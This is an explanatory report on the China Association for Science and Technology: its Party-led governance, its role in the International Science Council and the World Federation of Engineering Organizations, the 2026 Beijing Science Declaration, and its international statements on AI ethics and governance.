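# The China Association for Science and Technology: international science diplomacy and AI governance

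## What is CAST, and whom does it speak for?

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the umbrella body of China's national scientific and engineering societies. It was founded in 1958 and is based in Beijing. China classes it as a people's organization, a mass body that represents one social group, in this case scientists and engineers, and works under Communist Party leadership. The trade union federation and the women's federation are also people's organizations. Most of CAST's work is domestic, but it also represents Chinese science abroad.

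CAST belongs to the International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental body of academies, research organizations and scientific unions that formed in 2018 and is based in Paris. It is also a member of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO), which began in 1968 under UNESCO's patronage and whose members include national engineering bodies. Since 2004, CAST has had consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council, an accreditation that lets non-governmental organizations attend and contribute to UN meetings. CAST calls itself "non-governmental" in English but describes itself differently in Chinese.

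### Origins, members and work

CAST's English profile, *About Us*, traces the association's history to 1949, when leading scientific organizations met and called on their colleagues to help build the new state. Two national bodies followed in 1950, a federation of natural science societies and an association for popularizing science. They merged to form CAST in September 1958. According to the profile, the two bodies decided on the merger at a joint congress. *China Association for Science and Technology 2019 Budget*, a Chinese budget document available in English from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the Party's Central Committee approved the merger.

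CAST admits organizations rather than individuals. A physicist, for example, joins the Chinese Physical Society, which is a member of CAST. *ISC-CHINA*, Qin's early 2025 presentation to the ISC for CAST, gives the number of national member societies as 218; the English profile has an older figure of 210. CAST's charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), contains the membership rules, but a congress amended it in July 2026, so individual articles may now differ from the 2021 text. Below the national level, CAST has associations in provinces, cities and counties, and branches in universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies. Each provincial association takes guidance from CAST in Beijing but is led by the province's Party committee.

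These bodies hold conferences, edit journals, popularize science, set technical standards, recommend people for honours and give policy advice. *践行使命，聚力建设科技强国* (Dai 代, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists 1,150 science venues under CAST and its branches, along with 1,350 travelling science vans and over 9,000 standards drawn up by more than 140 national societies. These official totals, from just before a CAST congress, measure activity more than results. CAST also affects scientists' careers, because since a 2023 reform it has organized the societies' nominations of candidates for academician, the highest title in Chinese science.

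CAST is distinct from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research organization with its own institutes, and from the Ministry of Science and Technology, a central government department, though foreigners easily confuse it with either. The 16 units directly under CAST in 2019 were mainly service centres, along with a science museum, a journal and two institutes for policy and science popularization. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping spoke in Beijing on 8 July 2026 to a combined audience of CAST's congress and the general assemblies of the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Engineering, which met together as separate institutions. CAST is less clearly separate from government, because its charter has it organize its societies to take on work that the government entrusts or transfers to them, such as evaluating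 technology and certifying engineers.

### Who runs it

Formally, CAST's authority comes from its members. Delegates from the societies and provincial associations form a National Congress, which elects a National Committee, which elects the president. Gao (高, 2026), in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕*, and Zhang (张, 2026), in *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席*, reported the results of the latest elections in July 2026. Alongside these bodies, CAST has a leading Party members' group, a small committee of Party members inside the organization.

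| Body | How it is filled | What it does | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Congress | Societies, provincial associations and other bodies choose delegates after consultation | Meets every five years; sets policy, amends the charter, elects the National Committee | Eleventh congress, July 2026 |
| National Committee | Congress elects it | Meets yearly; elects president, vice-presidents and Standing Committee | 348 members |
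| Standing Committee | National Committee elects it | Meets about twice a year; leads between sessions, admits and removes member societies | 56 elected members |
| Secretariat | President nominates, Standing Committee approves | Runs daily work | He Junke, first secretary, and five others |
| Leading Party members' group | The Party appoints it | Sets direction and makes sure that Party policy takes effect | He Junke, secretary |

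CAST's president (some English reports say "chairman") is Wang Guangqian, a hydraulics scientist whom the National Committee elected on 11 July 2026. He succeeded Wan Gang, who had held the post for a decade, according to Caixin's *Hydraulics Scientist Tapped to Lead China's Top Science Association* (2026). CAST's own English profile is out of date. It still names Wan as president and lists membership of ICSU, one of the bodies that merged into the ISC in 2018. A Beijing Daily report of 20 October 2026, carried by the portal Qianlong (千龙网) as *2026年国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕 王光谦贺军科殷勇出席* (2026), confirms Wang as president.

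The same report gives He Junke three titles: secretary of the Party group, vice-president in charge of daily work, and first secretary of the secretariat. He therefore heads both the body that sets CAST's political direction and the body that runs its office. He trained as a rocket engineer and led the Communist Youth League before the Party moved him to CAST in May 2023, midway between two congresses. Wang is a member of the Academy of Sciences and belongs to the China Democratic League, one of the small parties that accept Communist leadership (Hong Kong China News Agency 香港中通社, *王光謙當選中國科協主席*, 2026). As president, he convenes the Standing Committee and nominates the secretariat, but He Junke controls the daily work. Two days after the election, He Junke chaired an enlarged meeting of the Party group on how to carry out the congress's decisions (Gao 高, *中国科协党组研究深入学习宣传贯彻"科协十一大"精神工作*, 2026).

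### Two descriptions of one body

CAST does not conceal its connection to the Party and the government. Its English profile opens by calling it China's "largest non-governmental organization of scientific and technological professionals" and, in the same sentence, a bridge that links the Party and the government to scientists. The profile later says that CAST has a place in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national political advisory body, where Wang is also a vice-chairman. The English site's menu, visible on CAST's *Membership* page, has an entry for the leading Party members' group.

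CAST sometimes leaves out its role as a bridge to the Party and government. The description it supplied for its booth at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2020) matches the profile nearly word for word, but replaces that role with the statement that CAST "represents the country's science and technology community" and omits the paragraph on the CPPCC. In slides for the ISC, Qin calls CAST "China's largest sci-tech NGO" and doesn't mention the Party.

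Article 1 of CAST's charter defines it as a mass organization of science and technology workers and a people's organization under the leadership of the Communist Party. The charter's nearest Chinese equivalent to "non-governmental" is *minjian*, roughly "among the people". The term appears only in Article 16, on international work, where it describes CAST's exchanges rather than CAST itself.

The lists of tasks differ as well. The first task in the charter is to guide scientists in studying Xi Jinping Thought and to publicize the Party's policies. The same article later includes conveying scientists' opinions and protecting their rights. The English profile lists eleven tasks, starting with academic exchange. It includes scientists' opinions and rights in fourth place but omits publicizing the Party's policies. The profile's age may explain some of the difference, but it cannot explain all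 of it, because the 2019 budget document already included spreading the Party's line in its first item.

The label "NGO" is fair in the narrow sense that CAST is not a government department, but a foreign reader will probably also take it to mean that members decide what the organization stands for, and that it could publicly oppose the government if they wished. Article 4 of CAST's charter gives the Party group the leading role, while Article 5 commits CAST to independence and to running its affairs democratically. Together, the two articles most naturally mean that CAST manages its own affairs within a political line that it does not set.

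### The case that it represents scientists

Still, CAST's claim to speak for scientists has a real basis. Its member societies are real professional bodies. To join, a society needs more than 1,000 individual members, leaders respected in their field and a record of academic exchange. Each society holds its own congress every four or five years, elects its council and adopts its charter. Member societies choose delegates to CAST's congress, can stand for election, and have a written right to criticize CAST's work. Working scientists fill many of the senior posts.

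CAST also does things that scientists want done. It supports young researchers, including nearly 10,000 doctoral students and engineers through two recent schemes, according to Dai, and it gives societies a say in who becomes an academician. Its president also meets members. On 22 July 2026 Wang took questions from more than 300 young researchers about careers, work with industry and prospects in the poorer western provinces. Gao's report of the session, *中国科协主席与青年科技工作者见面会在京举行* (高, 2026), says Wang also told them to align their thinking with the Party's decisions. It mentions no complaint that CAST promised to take up.

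Party writers argue that leadership by the Party is what makes representation possible. An essay in People's Daily (人民日报), *坚定走中国特色社会主义群团发展道路 团结动员广大科技工作者建功"十五五"* (2026), says that the learned societies of the late Qing dynasty and the early twentieth century wanted to save the country through science but failed because they lacked state backing and social support. Under the Party, it argues, scientists gain policy support, resources and an orderly channel for their demands, and a rule of one society per field prevents wasteful rivalry. The argument has some merit, because access to decision-makers is very valuable in China and CAST has it. But the rule also leaves scientists who dislike their society with no rival to join, and the essay states explicitly that the political character of these organizations comes first.

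### The case that it acts for the state

This control extends to the member societies. Under the charter, a member society must have a functioning Party organization, accept CAST's leadership and carry out its resolutions. It can leave only with the approval of CAST's Standing Committee. In its organization plan for 2021 to 2025, CAST (中国科协) reported that Party organizations and Party work now fully covered the societies. The charter lists state appropriations first among CAST's sources of income, ahead of donations and membership fees.

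Party leaders speak to CAST as a body they direct. At the July 2026 congress Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership committee, spoke for the Central Committee and told science associations at all levels to strengthen "ideological guidance", according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls on sci-tech workers to serve country through innovation* (2026). A longer Chinese account in China Education Daily (中国教育报), *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议* (2026), reports that he also told Party committees and governments to improve their leadership of CAST, and that the minister of science and technology brought greetings on behalf of the scientific community. Three days later the newly elected Wang told the National Committee that CAST's service should follow wherever the Party directs its central work.

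CSET's introduction to the budget translation says that CAST "is run by the Communist Party". The Party does have the last word, but much of what CAST does day to day is the ordinary professional work of a learned society. Chinese scholars have discussed this tension openly. Long Weiqiu and Pang Yu, whose paper a Beihang University journal introduced in *群团改革与科协组织专题* (2018), wrote that science mass organizations have a dual nature, and that reform should respect both sides but focus on making the social side more active. They presented the paper at a symposium that CAST had convened, so theirs was not a dissident view.

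The two cases apply to different questions. On journals, prizes, careers or research ethics, the societies have the expertise and room to speak for their members, and the Party wants them to. Where the Party has taken a position, the charter gives CAST no way to take a different one. The best evidence against this reading would be a decision changed by objections that scientists raised through CAST, but the official reports of the 2026 congress describe none.

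### What outsiders can observe

Anyone can read CAST's charter, its membership rules, the names of its office-holders, its leaders' speeches and at least some of its budgets. Its statements in international bodies are also on record.

How CAST makes its choices is mostly not public. Zhang listed the president and all 16 vice-presidents elected in July, but gave no vote totals or losing candidates. The Standing Committee sets the method for electing the congress that will produce the next Standing Committee, and it is hard to see how names reach the ballot. Caixin wrote that Wang had been "appointed", while the official reports said "elected", and the public record does not show how contested the election was. The Party group's meetings have official summaries, but the one from 13 July is almost entirely about studying and publicizing the leaders' speeches, and it records no disagreement or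 discussion of options.

This matters most to a foreign partner when CAST does something unwelcome, as with its 2026 funding decision over the AI conference NeurIPS. The partner cannot tell from the announcement whether the member societies asked for the measure, the secretariat thought of it, or an instruction came from higher up in the Party.

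## How does CAST work in international bodies and with foreign societies?

The first international organization CAST joined was the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which dates from 1946 and promotes solidarity among scientists of different countries, according to a China Daily report by Yan (2024), *Foreign experts praise scientific collaboration*. Elies Molins, the federation's co-chair, told the newspaper that China was a founding member, but CAST is younger than the federation, so Chinese scientists must first have belonged through another body. In 2022 the federation elected Zhao Zhongxian, an honorary member of CAST, as a vice-president and put two CAST members on its executive council, which met in Beijing in August 2024.

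By CAST's count, it and its societies take part in 875 international scientific organizations, in roles ranging from governing board member to subscriber. The ISC and WFEO matter most to CAST's work abroad because both have a recognized voice at the UN. CAST joined WFEO in 1981, according to *Top 10 global engineering achievements revealed at WFEO 2025* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN. CAST's membership in ICSU, the ISC's natural-science predecessor, depended on a political compromise over Taiwan.

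### The Taipei formula

Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research academy, also belonged to ICSU. Taiwan took part as "The Academy of Science Located in Taipei", which gave the academy's location without settling which country Taipei is in. The name was about two decades old when the academy's president, Wong Chi-huey, explained the terms at a press conference covered by the Taipei Times in *Wong Chi-huey* (2008), so the compromise dates from the 1980s. Wong said he would not try to change the arrangement because China did not take part under the name "China" either.

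The International Science Council (ISC) keeps a similar ambiguity. CAST belongs to its Category 2, which covers broad scientific bodies in "a country, region or territory", according to *2025 General Assembly* (2025), the draft minutes of the ISC's meeting in Muscat, Oman.

The compromise settled membership, but disputes over Taiwan's name continued. Wong complained that ICSU's website gave "China Taipei" as the birthplace of Lee Yuan-tseh, a former head of Academia Sinica, and that foreign journals kept changing "Taiwan" to "Taiwan, a province of China" in authors' addresses. Lee had just won election as ICSU's next president, however, which shows a limit to Beijing's influence at the time. The International Science Council (ISC) now receives money from both sides of the strait, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists CAST and a disaster-research centre in Taipei among its outside funders.

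### How China prepares its positions

Chinese scientists are represented in the ISC in two ways. CAST is a member, and its societies belong to the international unions of their disciplines, which are also members. The Chinese Mathematical Society, for example, belongs to the International Mathematical Union. A national committee called ISC-China, centred on CAST, coordinates both. It has about 100 members, according to Qin. Some come from CAST, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the national societies. The others are Chinese scientists who hold posts in the ISC or its unions, invited experts and young researchers.

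The full committee meets once a year to coordinate China's part in ISC activities. Participants do most of the detailed work at seven or eight working meetings a year, where they discuss a specific ISC issue, reach a consensus and send it to the ISC as China's input. The committee also recommends candidates for governing posts and organizes joint bids to host conferences and programmes. A secretariat informs members through a newsletter.

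This system makes China an easy member for the ISC to deal with, because the ISC's small Paris office gets one considered answer instead of a dozen. But a consensus reached in advance hides any disagreement among Chinese scientists.

CAST recommended Zhu Yongguan, an environmental scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for the ISC's 16-member Governing Board. On 20 December 2024 the ISC announced his election as vice-president for membership for 2025 to 2028. CAST's *Chinese scientist elected Vice-President of ISC* (2024) describes the margin as "a significant majority" but gives no figures. At the Muscat assembly a month later, the international unions called for more transparency in board elections and for at least two candidates for president-elect. Their complaint was about the ISC's procedures in general, and the minutes do not connect it with Zhu.

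By May 2026 Zhu was also president of ISC-China, according to CAST's *2026 Plenary Meeting of the China National Committee* (2026). Leaders of national committees are natural candidates for office in an international federation, but his two roles could conflict. As vice-president he answers to all the members, while as head of ISC-China he leads the body that decides one member's position. A new dispute over the name of the Taipei member, for instance, would presumably fall within his portfolio.

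### Money and meetings

In October 2024 the International Science Council (ISC) and CAST launched a two-year, CAST-funded programme for early- and mid-career researchers, especially those from low- and middle-income countries. The ISC's *New ISC-CAST initiative to empower Early- and Mid-Career Researchers worldwide* lists plans for leadership training, a podcast, places at major scientific events and residencies at research institutions in China and elsewhere. People's Daily's *Joint efforts to boost young scientists' growth* (2024) describes the residencies as visiting fellowships on sustainable development.

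Some of the planned activities have taken place. According to the International Science Council, the programme helped 25 young scientists attend the Muscat assembly, where 50 people joined a round table on how new researchers take part in policy and international work. It also produced a six-part podcast on scientific careers with the journal Nature. A science diplomacy workshop took place in Beijing. The Council's account does not mention any residencies, and it reports only activities, so it is too early to know whether the programme has given anyone more say in science policy.

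CAST gave the ISC money when the ISC was short of funds. Income from membership dues had not grown since 2019, and about half of the ISC's income came from other sources, mostly fixed-term grants. In Muscat, members rejected a 2% rise in dues by 59% to 41% of the weighted votes. A funder is very welcome then and can help decide which projects go ahead. But the ISC does not depend on CAST alone. It thanked seven outside supporters for 2025, including CAST, the US National Science Foundation, a New Zealand ministry and Canada's development research agency.

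He Junke, the head of CAST's Party group, met the ISC's president, Peter Gluckman, in Beijing on 29 May 2025. CAST's own account, *He Junke meets with ISC President Peter Gluckman* (2025), reports that He said CAST opposed any obstacles to international scientific cooperation and would actively support the ISC's initiatives. Gluckman said that the centre of scientific development was moving from West to East and from North to South, and spoke of China's potential to lead in innovation. They also discussed young researchers and the theme of the ISC's 2026 midterm meeting, which CAST was to host. The account mentions no new agreement.

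### The October 2026 meeting in Beijing

CAST had secured the midterm meeting well before that conversation. Gluckman told the Muscat assembly that CAST had made a firm offer and that the Governing Board had decided to invite it to host. Zhu joined the board only at that assembly, so he probably had no part in the decision. Xinhua later presented CAST's bid as a national one, writing that CAST had won the hosting rights "on behalf of our country".

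The meeting opened on 19 October 2026, with more than 1,000 participants from 88 countries and regions. The ISC was the main host, and CAST organized the meeting with the two academies and Beijing's city government. Gao and Jin (高、金, 2026), in *2026国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕*, described three days of public talks, called the Beijing Science Dialogue, followed by two days of meetings mainly for ISC members. Ten satellite meetings ran alongside the public talks. *Save the Date*, from the international disaster-research programme IRDR, gives 20 October as the opening date of the programme's own symposium at Beijing Normal University.

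The main public product was the Beijing Science Declaration, which organizers read out at the closing ceremony on 21 October. It makes four broad commitments: to keep global science open, to develop responsible AI, to strengthen science's ties with society through trust and participation, and to build the future together. In *《北京科学宣言》——新的开始，新的长征*, Zuo (左, 2026), who took part in the consultation on the text, counts 18 specific commitments. She writes that the declaration asks for developing regions to share in leading data analysis and owning the resulting intellectual property, instead of serving only as places to collect data. The declaration recognizes that AI brings major opportunities for research along with risks to research integrity, accountability, public trust and the environment.

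The declaration is written in the name of scientists, heads of scientific organizations, government representatives and youth networks from around the world, but it is less clear how much they shaped it. Eleven months earlier, the International Science Council's *ISC Midterm Meeting/Beijing Science Dialogue* (2025) had already listed a "Beijing Declaration" for the closing slot and invited members to propose topics and write input papers. Zhu presented the declaration at the opening ceremony, before most of the discussions. Reports of the closing ceremony mention no vote, and the members' own meeting began only the next day. None of this is unusual for the ISC, whose Muscat gathering in 2025 also ended with a declaration named after the host city.

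One phrase in the declaration clearly reflects the host's influence. The closing passage, as quoted in Beijing Youth Daily's *中外科学界代表发布《北京科学宣言》* (2026), commits the signatories to building "a community with a shared future for humanity", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy. CAST's president, Wang Guangqian, had used the same phrase in his opening speech, according to 千龙网. The organizers planned to send the declaration to the UN through the ISC, which would circulate the slogan under an international scientific body's name. That is a real but small diplomatic gain, since most scientific academies could accept the commitments around it.

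In an article for the Chinese state news site Guangming Online, Zhan (战, 2026), *从《北京科学宣言》里，我们能读懂什么？*, called the declaration a forceful answer to "individual countries" that politicize science and split global innovation networks, though the passages that Chinese newspapers quoted from it name no country.

The hosts also used the meeting to promote Chinese science and Beijing. A video at the opening showed five Chinese products, including a global dataset for sustainable development and a ranking of scientific journals. Beijing's mayor offered to help more international scientific organizations settle there. Liu (刘, 2026) reported in *推动北京科学对话成果融入全球议程* that the city's science association has been trying to attract their headquarters. An organization that moves its headquarters brings jobs, visitors and regular contact with its officers, and these benefits would probably last longer than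 any declaration.

### Engineers and foreign societies

CAST's best-known figure in engineering is Gong Ke, a communications engineer and former president of Nankai University. He was president of WFEO from 2019 to 2021 and is a vice-president of ISC-China. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he was elected in 2026 to chair the first governing board of UNESCO's International Institute for STEM Education. The institute is separate from the ISC and WFEO.

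Gong stayed active in WFEO after his presidency. WFEO's *Biennial Report 2023* lists him on the executive council for the years to 2025, as chair of a task force on training engineers in Africa. He Jing held China's seat, one of 11 for national members, and the Chinese environmental scientist Geng Yong was acting chair of the committee on engineering and the environment. Chinese engineers did not hold the top posts in those years. Mustafa Shehu of Nigeria was president, and Norlida Buniyamin chaired the Committee on Engineering for Innovative Technologies (CEIT), which had earlier drafted the federation's AI principles. The United States rejoined the federation in this period.

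CAST brought a major WFEO meeting to China, as it had with the ISC. The federation's 2025 General Assembly opened in Shanghai on 13 October, with nearly 300 international delegates from more than 60 countries and regions. WFEO organized it with CAST, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the city government. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Party's top leadership committee, spoke at the opening and called for openness, cooperation and joint governance. The organizers also announced ten global engineering achievements of the year, including the language model DeepSeek, a Chinese canal project, Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Perseverance rover on Mars. CGTN says the selection involved nominations, surveys and a judging committee, but the list mainly serves to place Chinese engineering beside famous foreign work.

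The most substantial exchange is the Engineering Capacity Building for Africa Programme, which Gong's task force leads. It started in Nairobi on 17 March 2025 and aims to train more than 100,000 engineers over ten years. Shehu wrote in WFEO's report that its first support came from the Federation of African Engineering Organizations and from "the Chinese government through" CAST, so even a sympathetic partner describes CAST as a channel for government support. UNESCO, the UN's industrial and environmental agencies and the African Academy of Sciences later pledged support.

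At the August 2024 meeting of the World Federation of Scientific Workers in Beijing, Malick Fall, its vice-president from Senegal, said that China's scientific engagement with Africa remained limited. He wanted China to prioritise joint research with African countries, and named AI and renewable energy as Chinese strengths. He Junke told the meeting that CAST was willing to work with the federation on international research programmes and on support for young and female scientists. Yan's report includes no budget or timetable for this work.

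In a third exchange, held in the Chinese city of Taizhou in November 2024, engineering federations from Africa, the Americas, and Asia and the Pacific signed an accord on recognizing each other's systems for accrediting engineering degrees. The accord is meant to help engineers work across borders. UNESCO and WFEO witnessed the signing. CAST was not a signatory, so the accord is better evidence of China's role as a meeting place for engineers than of CAST's own negotiating.

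### Ordinary participation or a bid for influence?

Hosting, funding and nominating are normal ways to take part in an international body. Oman's government hosted the 2025 assembly of the International Science Council (ISC) and signed a letter of intent for a regional ISC office. At that assembly, the French Academy of Sciences proposed giving a Governing Board seat to the chair of a committee that would deal with France, the ISC's host country. One objection was that other members who pay high dues might ask for the same, but the proposal won 88% of the weighted votes. By comparison, CAST's efforts to win one vice-presidency and host one midterm meeting look unremarkable given China's scientific output.

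*China's Presence in International Science and Technology Activities*, a 2024 survey by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, makes a similar argument. It compares China's efforts with the American Fulbright exchanges and calls it natural for any scientifically capable country to seek a larger international presence. But it reports that some Western countries regard China's growing activity in culture, academia and science as unwelcome foreign influence and have taken countermeasures. It counts CAST among the bodies that carry out Chinese policy, and cites Japanese scholars who see a deliberate strategy. One book it discusses, edited by Tomoki Kamo, defines the power China seeks as including the ability to embed its will in international organizations. These criticisms concern China as a whole more than specific acts by CAST.

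CAST's partners have answered such worries mainly by defending cooperation. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, said at the Beijing meeting that most non-military academic work still had wide scope for cooperation, which built trust for future crises. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then the ISC's president-elect, said that science could keep dialogue open while other cooperation was under strain. Dai (代, 2026) reported both remarks in *以科学为舟赴美好未来*. Pascal Janots of the French federation of scientific workers told China Daily in 2024 that Western disregard for Chinese achievements came from ideological bias. All three spoke to Chinese newspapers at events in China, and those newspapers were unlikely to print a guest's doubts about the host.

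The best evidence of strategic intent is CAST's own summary of ISC-China's plenary in May 2026, which a member of CAST's Party group addressed. The plenary emphasized the need to "seize the strategic initiative" in improving the global governance of science and technology, and called for systematically building up "a contingent of experts serving in international organizations". Other countries also want their scientists in such posts, but in China a single committee, attended by Party officials, links the selection of candidates, the agreed positions and the hosting bids to a national goal. The summary also says that the Beijing meeting should foster openness, trust and collaboration. Both aims can be sincere, since a country gains more influence from an international body that others trust.

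CAST says openly that it seeks influence, and it pursues that influence through ordinary methods. There is weaker evidence that it uses these exchanges to recruit talent or acquire technology. The recorded results are travel grants, a podcast, training plans and declarations, none of which involves a transfer of sensitive technology. Residencies and new headquarters in Beijing could still help China recruit researchers, and scientific contact always carries some knowledge across borders. Foreign partners have more reason for care when an exchange includes laboratory access, unpublished data or research with military uses.

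CAST's influence over the ISC's decisions is also hard to demonstrate. CAST is one of about 210 voting members, and in Muscat those members rejected even their own board's proposal on dues. The strongest proof would be an ISC position that changed because of input from ISC-China. The closest example so far is one Chinese diplomatic phrase in the Beijing declaration.

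## What does CAST say abroad about AI ethics and governance?

CAST speaks abroad about AI mostly through other bodies. An engineering federation issued the first major text in 2020, the Chinese and Zambian missions to the UN convened two meetings in New York, and 16 societies affiliated with CAST published a detailed initiative in April 2026. CAST was involved in all of these, but some are better evidence of its views than others.

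### Seven principles for engineers

WFEO released its principles on 4 March 2020, the first World Engineering Day. In WFEO's *Big Data and AI Principles in Engineering*, engineers are to treat the sustainable development of humanity and the planet as their main measure of success. The seven principles ask them to do the following:

- **Good for humanity and its environment:** respect human dignity and autonomy, serve human rights, and protect cultural continuity and ecological diversity.
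- **Inclusiveness, fairness, public awareness and empowerment:** find and correct bias in data, involve vulnerable groups, and help people deal with disruptions such as job loss.
- **Opening and sharing while respecting privacy and data integrity:** share data promptly, use private data only with informed consent, and protect first-hand engineering records.
- **Transparency:** keep data traceable from its origin to its last use, and explain what a system can and cannot do.
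- **Accountability:** obey laws and technical standards, and keep responsibility traceable through a system's whole life.
- **Peace, safety and security:** identify risks to life and property, and test systems thoroughly under real-world conditions.
- **Collaboration:** work across disciplines, industries and countries.

The instructions closest to engineers' technical work are the most precise. For example, a client can check whether someone tested a system against its specifications. Other instructions use softer verbs, such as "pay attention to" and "make efforts". *Big Data and AI Principles in Engineering* (Peng, 2020), the launch-day slides by the head of the drafting committee, is firmer in places. It says engineers should "guarantee" that a system's inputs and outputs are verifiable, while the published text says only that they should pay attention to this.

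CEIT, WFEO's committee on innovative technologies, set up a working group to write the principles. Peng Jing chaired it. Gong Ke, then WFEO's president, sat on the group's advisory board with Liu Chuang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tariq Durrani of the University of Strathclyde. Most of the 13 ordinary members came from countries other than China, including Britain, Italy, Serbia, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Australia. The committee ran three rounds of surveys over a year and received comments from more than 40 organizations and experts, according to WFEO's *Promoting responsible conduct of Big Data and AI innovation and application*.

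CAST's formal link is to the committee that drafted the principles. WFEO's *Committee on Engg. for Innovative Technologies (CEIT)*, a profile covering the committee's work in 2022 and 2023, states that CAST had hosted it since 2015 and lists Peng under CAST. Although CAST hosted the committee and provided its chair, it would be wrong to read the principles as CAST policy. The federation issued them, foreign engineers helped to write them, and the sources Peng cited on launch day were also foreign: the engineering institute IEEE, an Oxford research agenda and a European Union white paper.

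Gong had earlier presented a more ambitious programme to the UN on WFEO's behalf. In his slides, *Promoting Responsible AI innovation for Sustainable Development*, he proposed that agreement on ethics should lead to laws, and then to technical standards against which AI systems could be tested. He also wanted the UN to promote a treaty restricting AI weapons. The principles cover the first step, agreement on ethics, and leave out the treaty. CEIT's later work was largely webinars, seminars and exhibitions, and its profile lists no engineering society that adopted the principles.

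### Meetings at the United Nations

CAST's second channel is the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of UN member states that China and Zambia co-chair. Capacity-building here means helping countries, mainly developing ones, gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. CAST cannot be a member because it is not a state, but it sponsors events and supplies speakers.

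On 6 May 2025 CAST co-sponsored a side event with the Chinese and Zambian missions at UN headquarters. More than 100 representatives of over 70 countries and international organizations attended, according to CAST's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025). Speakers included the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain and the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency. Luo Hui, a member of CAST's Party group, said CAST was responding to the Chinese government's AI governance initiative by encouraging open dialogue among experts and helping developing countries. Gong Ke and Liu He, an academician from a petroleum research institute, presented practical uses of AI.

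The group met again on 5 May 2026 to discuss AI in engineering. More than 120 people came, a larger audience than before, but they represented fewer countries and organizations (over 50). According to CAST's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026), the association's international department helped organize the meeting. Luo proposed moving from "framework consensus" to "sector-specific deep dives" so that developing countries (the Global South) could take an equal part in AI development. CAST's account calls Luo the executive secretary of the Party group, but Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) calls Luo a "member", which fits better with He Junke's position as the Party group's secretary.

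The Chinese speakers included Guo Huadong, who heads a centre that uses big data to track sustainable development, Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They spoke about engineering skills, computing in deep space, and disaster prevention. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science, added that China accounted for about 60% of the world's AI patents and that its open-source communities had developed more than 170,000 models (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for stronger intl cooperation on AI*). Those figures measure what China produces and are little guide to what other countries have received.

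Luo's proposal is sensible but limited. A flood-warning project is easier to agree on than a general rule for AI, and people can see whether it works. However, CAST's account names no partner countries, budgets or dates for the deep dives. Neither of its accounts records any discussion of AI accidents, misuse or loss of control. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, came closest to a wider agenda in 2026, when he wanted cooperation on policy and science as well as capacity-building.

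### CAST's own forum

CAST has more freedom to choose the subject at the World Science and Technology Development Forum, which it launched in 2019. The 2025 forum opened in Beijing on 27 October under the theme "AI for Science and Development". More than 120 foreign guests from 33 countries and regions attended, according to a report on the portal NetEase (2025). Wan Gang, then CAST's president, proposed pooling efforts to change how research is done, combining emerging technologies with industries from farming to health care, and deepening scientific exchange.

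None of the three deals with the risks of AI or rules for it. The ten parallel sessions covered subjects such as robots, manufacturing, green hydrogen and open science, and none had AI safety or governance in its title. The organizers also announced five results, including two industry standards for smart manufacturing, a study of AI in hydrogen energy and a platform for sharing scientific knowledge and data.

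The theme had shifted to future industries by the October 2026 forum in Chongqing. Wang Guangqian, Wan's successor, spoke there of raising the governance of technology to a new level, and the head of the UN's economic and social department promised closer work with CAST on open science, according to Phoenix's Chongqing site (凤凰网重庆). Two days earlier, at the ISC's meeting in Beijing, Wang had called for responsible AI, sound rules on research ethics and a narrower digital divide, Guangming Online reported.

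The most concrete promise that month was an agreement between CAST and the World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), which supports science in developing countries, to fund 100 research visits to China a year by young scientists. Jiang and Long (江、龙, 2026), in *AI时代，让青年相遇让思想碰撞*, reported the agreement from a young scientists' summit where He Junke also promised to promote open-source platforms and shared data. The visits are not limited to AI, but the agreement specifies a number, unlike CAST's statements on AI governance.

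### The initiative by 16 societies

On 13 April 2026, weeks after CAST and several societies had announced boycotts of the AI conference NeurIPS, 16 societies published an initiative that is the closest thing to a CAST position on AI governance. Its Chinese title means roughly "science and technology societies' initiative on global AI governance". The English title, *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance*, attaches "global" to the society instead, which makes the initiative sound like the work of a worldwide body.

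No report names a signatory from outside China. *New initiative advocates for global AI governance* (Jiang, 2026) describes all 16 signatories as Chinese and names four: the national societies for automation, electronics, computing and AI. The preamble's "global academic consensus" is therefore something the societies hope to build.

Accounts differ on who coordinated the drafting. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* and CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* both name the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association. But an introduction to the Chinese text credits CAST with organizing the work. The introduction is better evidence because a youth science-education association under CAST reposted the text from CAST's own news channel, while the two foreign reports are so similar that they probably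 come from one press release. CAST may well have convened the societies and left the launch to the policy association.

The initiative has five parts:

- **Welfare:** research should serve the common interests of humanity, and successful uses of AI should spread to other places.
- **Security:** AI must stay under human control, and ethics review should run through the whole life of a research project.
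- **Equal participation:** every country has a right to take part in AI research and governance and to set policies that suit its own conditions. The societies oppose "technological hegemony", academic barriers and exclusive "small circles".
- **Cooperation:** scientists should work with governments and international organizations, and help to bring about an AI governance institution within the UN framework.
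- **Public understanding:** societies should explain what AI can currently do and what its risks are, answer public concerns and tighten ethical checks in academic publishing.

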